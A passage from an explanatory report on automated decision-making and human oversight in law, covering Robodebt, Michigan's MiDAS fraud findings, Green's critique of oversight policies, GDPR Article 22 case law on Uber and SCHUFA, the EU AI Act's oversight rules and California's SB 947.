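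The scheme that became known as Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. Software took a recipient's yearly pay, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income she had reported. If the average was higher, the department asked her to show that she had not under-reported. If she failed to, it demanded repayment and could add a 10 per cent penalty. Some people had to account for wages they had earned five years earlier.

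A hypothetical example with simplified rules shows what went wrong. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A student works from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then leaves her job, starts a course and claims the benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. She owes nothing. But her employer has reported A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight. At that income, the benefit would be only A$300, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. Her debt is then A$2,600, or A$2,860 with the penalty.

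Suppose a second student earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, claimed the benefit for the same 13 fortnights and hid her wages. She was overpaid A$2,600. Her employer also reported A$13,000, so no calculation from the yearly figure can distinguish her from the honest student. Payslips or a call to the employer would have shown which student was overpaid. The software often averaged over the employment dates the employer had given instead of the whole year, but that helped only if the dates were right and the pay was steady.

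Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that income averaging in effect assumed stable earnings all year. This was especially unlikely for students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

The department planned to apply the process to 866,857 apparent discrepancies from three financial years. At 20,000 files a year, its officers would have needed about 43 years to work through them, so the expected savings depended on leaving the officers out. The inquiry's report, as reprinted in the advocacy group Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, says the aim was to reduce "and preferably obviate" human involvement on the department's side. If the results of an earlier pilot held at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned interventions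 would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

By the end of 2016 the scheme faced strong public criticism. The department paused it in January 2017, but in April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. It stopped only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

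The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that officials had colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and that the bodies meant to check the government had done nothing effective to stop them. It also knew of people who had died by suicide after the department alleged they owed money. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, on top of about A$112 million from an earlier settlement.

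### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) checked unemployment claims and decided whether claimants had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that it ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back to 2007. A finding of fraud brought a demand for repayment and penalties, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

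In Michigan, a small mismatch in reported earnings could be enough for a finding of fraud. Northern Express describes a woman who worked part-time while claiming unemployment benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but the state wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week. The figures differed, and the software recorded fraud without anyone looking at her file. She did not learn the details of the case against her until it was ending. Michigan's Auditor General found more generally that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

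The state later re-examined its findings. Associated Press (2017) reported an error rate of 93 per cent for cases the computer handled alone and about 44 per cent for cases with some staff involvement. Reporters have often compared these two rates, but they come from different stages of the review.

The 93 per cent figure comes from the first batch, and Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* gives the counts behind it. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published on the same day as the news report, gives a figure of 47.5 per cent for the staff cases, with the review about half finished. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final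 results for both groups.

| Stage of the review | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| Interim, May 2017 | Computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 6,872 (47.5%) |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

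The fair comparison is therefore between 85 and 44 per cent. If the 40,195 cases in the final count include the whole first batch, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the others, so the first batch was worse than the rest. The final count also leaves out 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed.

Claimants whose fraud findings were reversed could still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, they had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to defraud anyone. Calling them frauds was a serious error. The state refunded more than $20.8 million, and WKAR (2017) reports that it dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

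The error rate was about half as high when investigators handled the cases, but they probably account for only part of that difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random. It sent some accusations to investigators and let the computer decide the others, and the two groups may have differed from the start. A rough calculation suggests that they did. Suppose that 85 of every 100 accusations were wrong in both groups, and that investigators dropped only wrong ones. To get the share of wrong findings down to 44 per cent, they would have had to drop about 73 of the 85, or 86 per cent. The 22,589 remaining findings would then have come from about 84,000 referrals, and the agency mentions nothing on that scale. More probably, the cases it referred were sounder to begin with.

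The comparison is better evidence that involving staff was not enough, because staff who apply a bad rule make the same mistakes as a program that applies it. The agency had to reverse 44 per cent of the 22,589 fraud findings that an investigator had handled, or nearly 10,000. In 72 per cent of the reversals counted in the interim review, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter to show that claimants had worked in weeks when they reported no pay. Robodebt made the same mistake by averaging income over a longer period. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, so the reviewers were applying a stricter rule than the original investigators.

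### Why old software is relevant

Neither system was AI in the current sense. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the inquiry's description of Robodebt as business rules "with no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, also says Robodebt was not technically an AI system, but he takes the inquiry's key message to be that a human should have been in the loop. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) also treats the scheme as a lesson about replacing human judgment, but notes that its basic method was illegal.

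A false debt notice does the same harm whether a programmer wrote the rule behind it or a model learned it from past cases, so a bar on unsupervised decisions serves the same purpose for both. But the kind of software affects which safeguard is likely to work. Anyone who read Robodebt's rule could have seen the problem before the first letter went out. A learned model has no such rule to read, and its mistakes may appear only when someone tests it on many cases. Prior review failed in Australia and Michigan even though it was easier there than it would be for most current AI systems.

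### Green's objection

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight, which might seem the obvious remedy for both scandals, can make matters worse. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers on American risk-assessment tools that describe what people should do when a government uses an algorithm. He found that they assume people can do these things, and that almost nobody had checked this assumption.

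Twenty of the 41 policies restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. An agency can avoid these restrictions by having a person approve decisions as a formality, and the restrictions rarely apply in courts and child welfare, where a person usually makes the final decision already. Fourteen policies stress officials' discretion to disagree with the algorithm, but Green argues that officials often use this discretion badly. American judges have frequently detained defendants whom a risk assessment recommended for release, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police officers in London instead trusted the algorithm too much, judging matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

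The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely. They suggest that the overseer should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and consider all other relevant factors. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which training did not remove automation bias. He thinks oversight is inherently difficult because a government adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

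Green's second charge is that even if overseers cannot do what the law expects of them, their presence can make a bad system look safe. His main example is the 2016 Wisconsin ruling on risk scores, in which the court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it may change some sentences, and then it needs to be good enough to do so. The court should have asked whether the score was good enough.

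The overseer also becomes a convenient person to blame. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the companies that made the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief called the investigation sloppy and said that facial recognition had not failed, although he admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use the system. He adds that even perfect overseers would not solve this problem. They would make it harder to argue that the police should not have such a system at all, by correcting its individual errors.

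The first charge is less convincing for welfare than for sentencing. Most of Green's evidence concerns people judging predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, but an Australian compliance officer could ask an employer for the missing weeks' pay records and so obtain information the software lacked. Green also acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The second charge depends less on how well overseers perform, since an agency can point to a competent caseworker as easily as to a careless one.

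### Institutional oversight in two stages

Green wants governments to keep human oversight of algorithms but stop treating it as sufficient. He proposes institutional oversight as the main control.

In the first stage, the agency must justify the system in writing before using it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition in Green's example, should be ruled out altogether. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and thorough tests show that the algorithm is accurate and fair, software may make it largely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, only people should decide. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may use the algorithm only to the extent that rigorous research shows a benefit.

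An agency that relies on overseers must also prove that its overseers can do the job. Green suggests testing people and the algorithm together in a laboratory, first with members of the public, which is cheap, and then with the officials who will use the algorithm. The agency should keep monitoring after launch, for instance by checking whether officials override the algorithm more often for people of one race than another.

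In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and cannot use the system until the public or an elected body has approved it. Green's model for local government is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency must publish a proposal, accept comments and respond to them.

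Neither welfare system would have been acceptable under this framework. Comparing an income with a limit needs little discretion, but averaging was an unreliable way to calculate the income. Green would therefore have left the decision to people unless research showed that the software helped. With reliable pay figures for each fortnight, he could have accepted an almost fully automated process, as Huq presumably would. Fraud is different because it depends on the claimant's intent, which MiDAS inferred from mismatched records. Green would have kept MiDAS out of that decision entirely.

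### Would a caseworker have stopped them?

The compliance officers of 2014 would have prevented most of Robodebt's false debts, if only because they could not have handled so many files. A strict bar on decisions without qualified oversight would have removed the financial case for the scheme. Critics can fairly call that a crude way to stop a bad policy, because it would also stop an accurate one.

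Officers inside the scheme could have done much less to prevent the harm. In January 2017, a long-serving employee told a journalist that colleagues had warned the department about incorrect debts, and that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the recipient or employer had already supplied. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these officers had the knowledge to avert the harm but not the causal power. Their approval would still have satisfied a law that required only human approval. In Michigan, investigators did take part, but they did not stop the quarterly averaging.

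Individual appeals exposed the fault but did not end it. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members struck down the use of averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. Huq allowed that reviewing single decisions might help diagnose wider faults. It did so here, but the department did not apply the tribunal's findings to everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal publish its significant social security decisions and that the agency bring important ones to senior officials' attention.

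### Would a prior legal review have stopped them?

In 2014 Australia's Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, obtained internal legal advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The advice was right, but the proposal that ministers approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem, and stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

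The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials of the other department while they prepared this proposal. It made a similar finding against Serena Wilson for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and referred nobody for prosecution because there was not enough admissible evidence.

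Green's second stage addresses part of this problem. If the department had been required to publish the calculation before using it, welfare lawyers and people with irregular jobs would probably have spotted the error within days. But publicity alone was not enough, because the scheme survived for almost three years after critics publicly explained what was wrong with it. The power to withhold approval matters more, and it has to belong to someone who doesn't need the savings. The ministers who approved Robodebt were elected, but they wanted the money for their budget.

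In Michigan, a legal opinion on quarterly averaging, obtained before October 2013, could have removed the largest cause of the reversals in the interim review. It would not have solved the problem of claimants who had been careless rather than dishonest. A trial in which an investigator independently examined a few hundred old cases would probably have revealed that problem. Green's first stage would require something similar.

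Institutional oversight can also give a bad system false legitimacy, just as Green says human oversight does. The Ombudsman's April 2017 report allowed the government to say that an independent body had examined Robodebt and found it lawful. Removing caseworkers from the process also did not make senior people answer for the scheme. Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, complained in The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* that nobody had held its designers to account.

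### Using both safeguards

Someone who supports a bar can accept most of Green's argument, because the two safeguards catch different mistakes. Institutional oversight is suited to catching a fault in the method, such as dividing a year's pay by 26, which no caseworker should have to correct 381,000 times. A caseworker is suited to catching a fault in one file, such as an employer's wrong dates or the Michigan claimant's halved payments, which no review before the launch could have foreseen. Green's framework allows caseworker review if the agency can show that its caseworkers do catch such faults. The two sides disagree about what should happen when the agency has no evidence either way. A simple oversight requirement would let it go ahead once it has appointed a reviewer, but Green's framework would not.

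The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with published algorithms and a clear path to review, and a body to monitor and audit such decisions. It also wanted agencies to consult front-line staff when designing programmes, and to attach any advice about the need for new legislation to proposals that go to ministers. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, credits the new arrangements with protecting individual rights better but thinks they do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

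Michigan now requires staff to review every accusation of unemployment fraud, and in 2022 it settled a class action for $20 million. The requirement has not ended the complaints. In 2021 a lawyer for claimants told Bridge Michigan that he was getting daily calls about similar problems, and state auditors later called for "improved human intervention" supported by proper internal controls.

Australia still lacked the general law on automation and the audit body in April 2026, according to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026). The article also criticises newer government assessment programs in which software determines the result. A person who objects can ask the department or the Administrative Review Tribunal for a review, but according to the article, even a reviewer who agrees that the decision is wrong can only order another assessment, after which the software decides again.

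## European law on automated decisions

Unlike Australia, the European Union has general rules on automated decisions, set out in two laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle prohibits solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person. The AI Act of 2024 generally allows automated decisions, but requires organisations to design and run certain AI systems so that people can oversee them.

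### The prohibition and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The software does not have to be AI. A scheme like Robodebt, which only did simple arithmetic, would probably have come under Article 22 if an agency had run it in Europe.

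In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody invokes it. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, could also mean that the protection applies only once a person objects, but the court rejected that reading.

An organisation may still leave the decision to a machine in three situations:

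- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. The preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Stricter conditions apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU added that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same rights. People are also entitled to know that software is deciding about them and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved".

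Article 22 therefore provides a right of review instead of a ban wherever an exception applies. If a bank can show that instant automated decisions are necessary for its loan contracts, it may send out refusals automatically, and a person looks at the file only if the applicant asks. Many applicants would not know to ask. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) mentions a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

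### The token human

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so organisations can try to avoid it by adding a nominal human step, as they could under the 1995 directive. A bank whose loan officer signs off every refusal without reviewing it can claim that the article does not apply, and so avoid its safeguards as well as its ban. The applicant then has no right under Article 22 to human intervention or an explanation of the system's logic. She would be better off if the bank had openly left the decision to the model under one of the article's exceptions, because she could then at least insist that a person look at her case.

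The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a defence of this kind in April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had accused several drivers of fraud and deactivated their accounts, which cost them much of their income. Nobody from the company had spoken to them. The drivers asked for the data and reasoning behind the decisions. Uber owed them some of this information only if the decisions were automated.

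Uber replied that the decisions were not fully automated, because members of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after the software signalled possible fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, reports that the judges found Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a symbolic act. The judges had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a first warning and a temporary block, then used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers with a member who assisted the drivers, notes that the lower court had decided this point in Uber's favour.

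Uber lost because it could not show what the Kraków team did, not because the court found that the team never changed anything. Placing the burden of proof on the company is sensible because a driver cannot see how it reviews cases. The company can easily record what its reviewers read, how long they took and how many decisions they reversed. The law firm BDK Advokati concludes in *Uber judgment* that human intervention has to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A qualified overseer also needs information, and a reviewer who never hears from the driver may have little more than the software had when it raised the alert.

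The Ola case extended the argument to less drastic decisions. According to WageIndicator, the subjects of the drivers' requests included a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the allocation of journeys. Across the linked cases, the court treated several of the companies' processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers. A driver can lose much of his income through many such small decisions without being dismissed.

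Accounts differ on how far the court limited companies' use of trade secrets. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, an entry in an EU agency's database, says that trade secrets cannot justify withholding information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. BDK Advokati describes a narrower finding, that Uber had not argued that a *complete* refusal was necessary and proportionate to protect its secrets. On that reading, a company could still withhold some details if it could justify doing so.

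The court found that Uber had breached the right of access of three of the four drivers. This won them information but did not in itself restore anyone's account. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by a drivers' union that supported the case, reports that an Amsterdam court later found Uber had not complied with the order for two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. A further €4,000 was to accrue for each day of delay.

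### A credit score that counted as the decision

In December 2023, eight months after the Amsterdam rulings, the CJEU ruled on a case where one company ran the software and another employed the human involved. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by assigning each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that she will behave as the others have. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong.

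SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It would not disclose the factors it used or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody had to explain the refusal to OQ, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU saw this as a gap in legal protection and a way to circumvent Article 22. It relied on the German court's finding that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, even if a bank employee formally makes another decision afterwards.

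The judgment did not outlaw credit scoring. An agency may still rely on one of the exceptions if it provides the required safeguards. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided a valid exception, because the statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

A bank may review applications carefully and still follow the score nearly every time. Suppose that 1,000 applicants have scores below the bank's limit and that 50 of them would repay. A perfect loan officer would refuse 950. An officer who caught 60 per cent of the score's mistakes, and made none of her own, would refuse 970, and one who never opened a file would refuse all 1,000. The more accurate the score, the smaller these differences become. To distinguish careful officers from careless ones, a regulator would have to measure the share of mistakes they catch, for example by including files with known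 errors in their work.

The CJEU avoided this difficulty by asking how much the score affected the outcome, instead of how attentively the officer worked. Its test is easier to apply, and it gives applicants a right to information from the company that holds it. But the test can also cover a bank whose officers examine every file and usually agree with a reliable score.

The reach of the Court's reasoning is also uncertain. The Court referred to circumstances involving three parties, in which the person affected would otherwise be unable to get an explanation from either company. A bank that builds its own model has both the score and the explanation, so this problem does not arise. An applicant could still argue that the model's output plays the same determining role, or rely on the Amsterdam approach and ask the bank to show what its officers did.

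Regulators have applied Article 22 to other scores. According to PPC Land, Austria's data protection authority ruled in September 2025 that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### The fine against Uber

The largest penalty for automated decisions so far also concerns Uber. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026. Uber has appealed and there is no final court decision yet, according to the authority's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, which the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, posted on 8 October.

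The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The French authority passed their complaint to the AP because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when their customer ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated them if the ratings stayed low. Uber had also not told drivers enough about these decisions. The AP says the company has since ended both violations.

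Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*) that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said that 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and excludes temporary suspensions, which may well have been more common. The Dutch regulator, the AP, has not published its own count.

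Letting software suspend an account for a short time has some merit. If a driver really is inflating fares by taking detours, passengers lose money every hour until a person reads the file. Banks block cards for similar reasons. But a driver who lives from week to week may not be able to afford even a short suspension, and a wrong one punishes him before anyone has heard his side. A company could reduce both harms by having a person review each suspension within hours, whether or not the driver complains. The initial suspension would still be an automated decision, so the company would need one of the exceptions.

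The fine clarifies the word "solely" less than its size suggests. The French authority's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The Amsterdam judges had considered the harder case, in which a team of people supposedly reviewed cases the software had flagged as suspicious. The fine alone doesn't establish how much such a team has to do.

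In draft guidance of March 2025, reported by PPC Land, the AP argued that human assessors must have genuine authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when there is reason to. A lawyers' commentary, Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, says that the AP applied the same principle in the Uber decision, counting a human review only if it was effective and could change the outcome.

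The amount may also change. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge. The AP's fine was a little under half the legal maximum of 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which would have been about €1.78 billion.

A newer Dutch case could have wider effects than the fine. In the collective action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver to offer a ride. If the claim succeeds in full, Uber will have to change how it sets pay and allocates work, because no person could approve each of these decisions while a passenger waits. Uber's most likely defence is that automation is necessary for its contract with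 the driver, but the foundation denies that any exception applies.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

Unlike Article 22, which regulates decisions, the AI Act regulates systems. Its oversight rules cover systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to select job applicants, score people's creditworthiness, assess claims for public benefits or grade students. The rules divide duties between the *provider*, who develops the system, and the *deployer*, who uses it. If a software company sells a scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

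Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The extent of the oversight measures depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must build some measures into the product where technically feasible, and the deployer carries out others. The Act lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Most of the list corresponds to the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed.

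| What the overseer must be able to do | Condition it mainly serves |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access and self-control |
| Interpret the output correctly | Epistemic access |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Causal power |

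Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is closer to a definition of a qualified overseer than anything in Article 22. It does not mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it. It also does not mention the overseer's intentions, so a deployer could appoint someone whose bonus depends on refusing claims.

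### Why this is not a ban

Neither article forbids automated decisions. A bank could let its credit model send refusals automatically and appoint a trained employee to monitor it, with the power to stop it or reverse a refusal. The employee would be on the loop, and the bank could satisfy the AI Act without anyone reading most of the files. Article 22 of the GDPR governs whether the model may refuse people on its own. If the bank can rely on that article's contract exception, it may combine automatic refusals with general monitoring and a review for applicants who ask.

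If a loan officer studies the score, considers the rest of the file and makes up her own mind, Article 22 may no longer apply, but the AI Act does. A commentary in the National Law Review likewise says that an employment system may be high-risk even where a human formally makes the final decision. It adds that oversight must then be substantive, so that the person can assess the output critically and depart from it.

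Huq might well prefer this arrangement to a bar, because it does not require a reviewer to second-guess every decision of an accurate system. It also gives the company that designed the system some responsibility that a token reviewer cannot take over. But a company can provide the means of oversight and then give its overseer little chance to use them. Someone who monitors ten thousand refusals a day is very unlikely to press the override button at the right moment, even if the button works. Much will depend on how strictly regulators interpret "effectively" in Article 14.

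The Act comes closest to a bar in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a street camera with a police database. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people, each with the necessary competence, training and authority, have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

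To see what a second reviewer adds, suppose that each reviewer rejects 60 per cent of false matches and 5 per cent of true ones. One reviewer would accept 40 per cent of the false matches. If two must agree and their mistakes are independent, they would accept only 16 per cent, but they would also reject nearly 10 per cent of the true matches. Their mistakes may not be independent, however, because two officers who trust the software and look at the same pair of similar faces will tend to accept the same false match. The requirement to verify the match *separately* helps only if the second officer doesn't know what the first concluded. Even then, they may make the same mistakes because both know the system's result.

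The two-person rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation, but a delay may let a dangerous suspect escape. Even where the two-person rule does not apply, a separate provision bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of a remote biometric identification system. One competent officer could satisfy that provision, but a careless one might too, because it depends on the word "solely", as Article 22 does.

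### Awareness of automation bias

The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this requirement leaves the causes of the bias largely in place. People defer to a system partly because of how its designers present the output and partly because of their own working conditions. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still see the recommendation in large green letters before she sees the evidence, or have a manager who asks for an explanation only when she disagrees with the system.

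Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise how the Act divides responsibility. The provider has the duty to enable awareness, but the deployer controls staffing, workloads and incentives. Awareness would also be difficult for a regulator to enforce, because an overseer who wrongly accepts a recommendation may have been biased or may have weighed the evidence and made an honest mistake, and the file would look the same in either case. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly, and suggest that the technical standards that will add detail to the Act should draw on research into how people work with AI.

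The evidence mostly supports them, since neither experience nor training removed automation bias in the experiments that the EDPS and Green describe. Research cited by Sterz and colleagues suggests that the requirement could still help if providers did not just print a warning in the manual but also trained overseers on real examples of the system's errors. Article 14's general duty to make effective oversight possible expressly includes interface tools, so it could also support stricter design requirements. For example, a standard might require reviewers to record a provisional judgment before they see the system's recommendation.

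The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, these arguments cannot be tested in practice, and a European who wants to challenge an automated decision about a job or a loan has to rely mainly on Article 22.

### Proposals to relax Article 22, and the British change

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, the proposal would rewrite the individual right as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also state that an organisation may decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. The package was still a proposal when the AP fined Uber in August 2026.

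The second change matters more than the first. At present, someone who objects to an automated refusal can argue that it was not "necessary" for the contract, because the bank could have asked an employee to decide. An employee could make almost any such decision, so the exception would rarely apply if "necessary" were read strictly. The amendment would remove that argument and make the contract exception available to many more companies. PPC Land suggests that this would have changed the analysis of Uber's conduct. That may be right, but Uber would still have had to connect the automatic deactivations with its contracts, and the amendment would not excuse a failure to tell drivers about them.

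The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU, but has already loosened its limits on automated decisions further than the EU has. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations no longer need a contract, a legal authorisation or explicit consent for most solely automated decisions. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), an article by a British law firm, explains that organisations can now rely on their "legitimate interests", a much broader ground that includes ordinary commercial purposes. They must tell people about the decision and let them contest it, including through human review. Decisions based on sensitive data still face tighter restrictions.

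For most decisions, Britain has replaced a ban with a right of review. A British bank can let its model refuse a loan because this is quicker and cheaper, and a person looks at the applicant's file only if she complains. Huq expected this arrangement to favour people with money and education, but someone who thinks that most reviewers add errors will welcome their seeing fewer cases.

The British statute is clearer than the European one, however, about token human involvement. It defines a solely automated decision as one with no *meaningful* human involvement, and anyone applying the definition must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Drivers in Amsterdam had to appeal to get a court to apply the same test. A British company that employs people just to click "approve" must still provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Mills & Reeve also warns that Uber's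 process would not necessarily have been lawful in the UK under the relaxed rule.

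## Hiring and dismissal in law and experiment

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to dismiss or discipline an employee by software alone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it makes no exception for decisions that a contract requires or that the employee has agreed to. It also covers employers who involve a person but rely mainly on software. Article 22 refers only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so European courts have had to interpret that word to include this practice.

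### What SB 947 requires

The Act applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the result assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces in full, excludes calculators, databases and spam filters. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026) think the Act could cover attendance trackers and customer-rating systems whose scores feed into personnel decisions.

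*SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the kind of mistake the Act is meant to catch. A company installed AI cameras in its delivery vans to rate how safely people drove. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut in front of them, and some drivers missed a bonus as a result. Suppose such a company wants to dismiss a driver for her low safety score.

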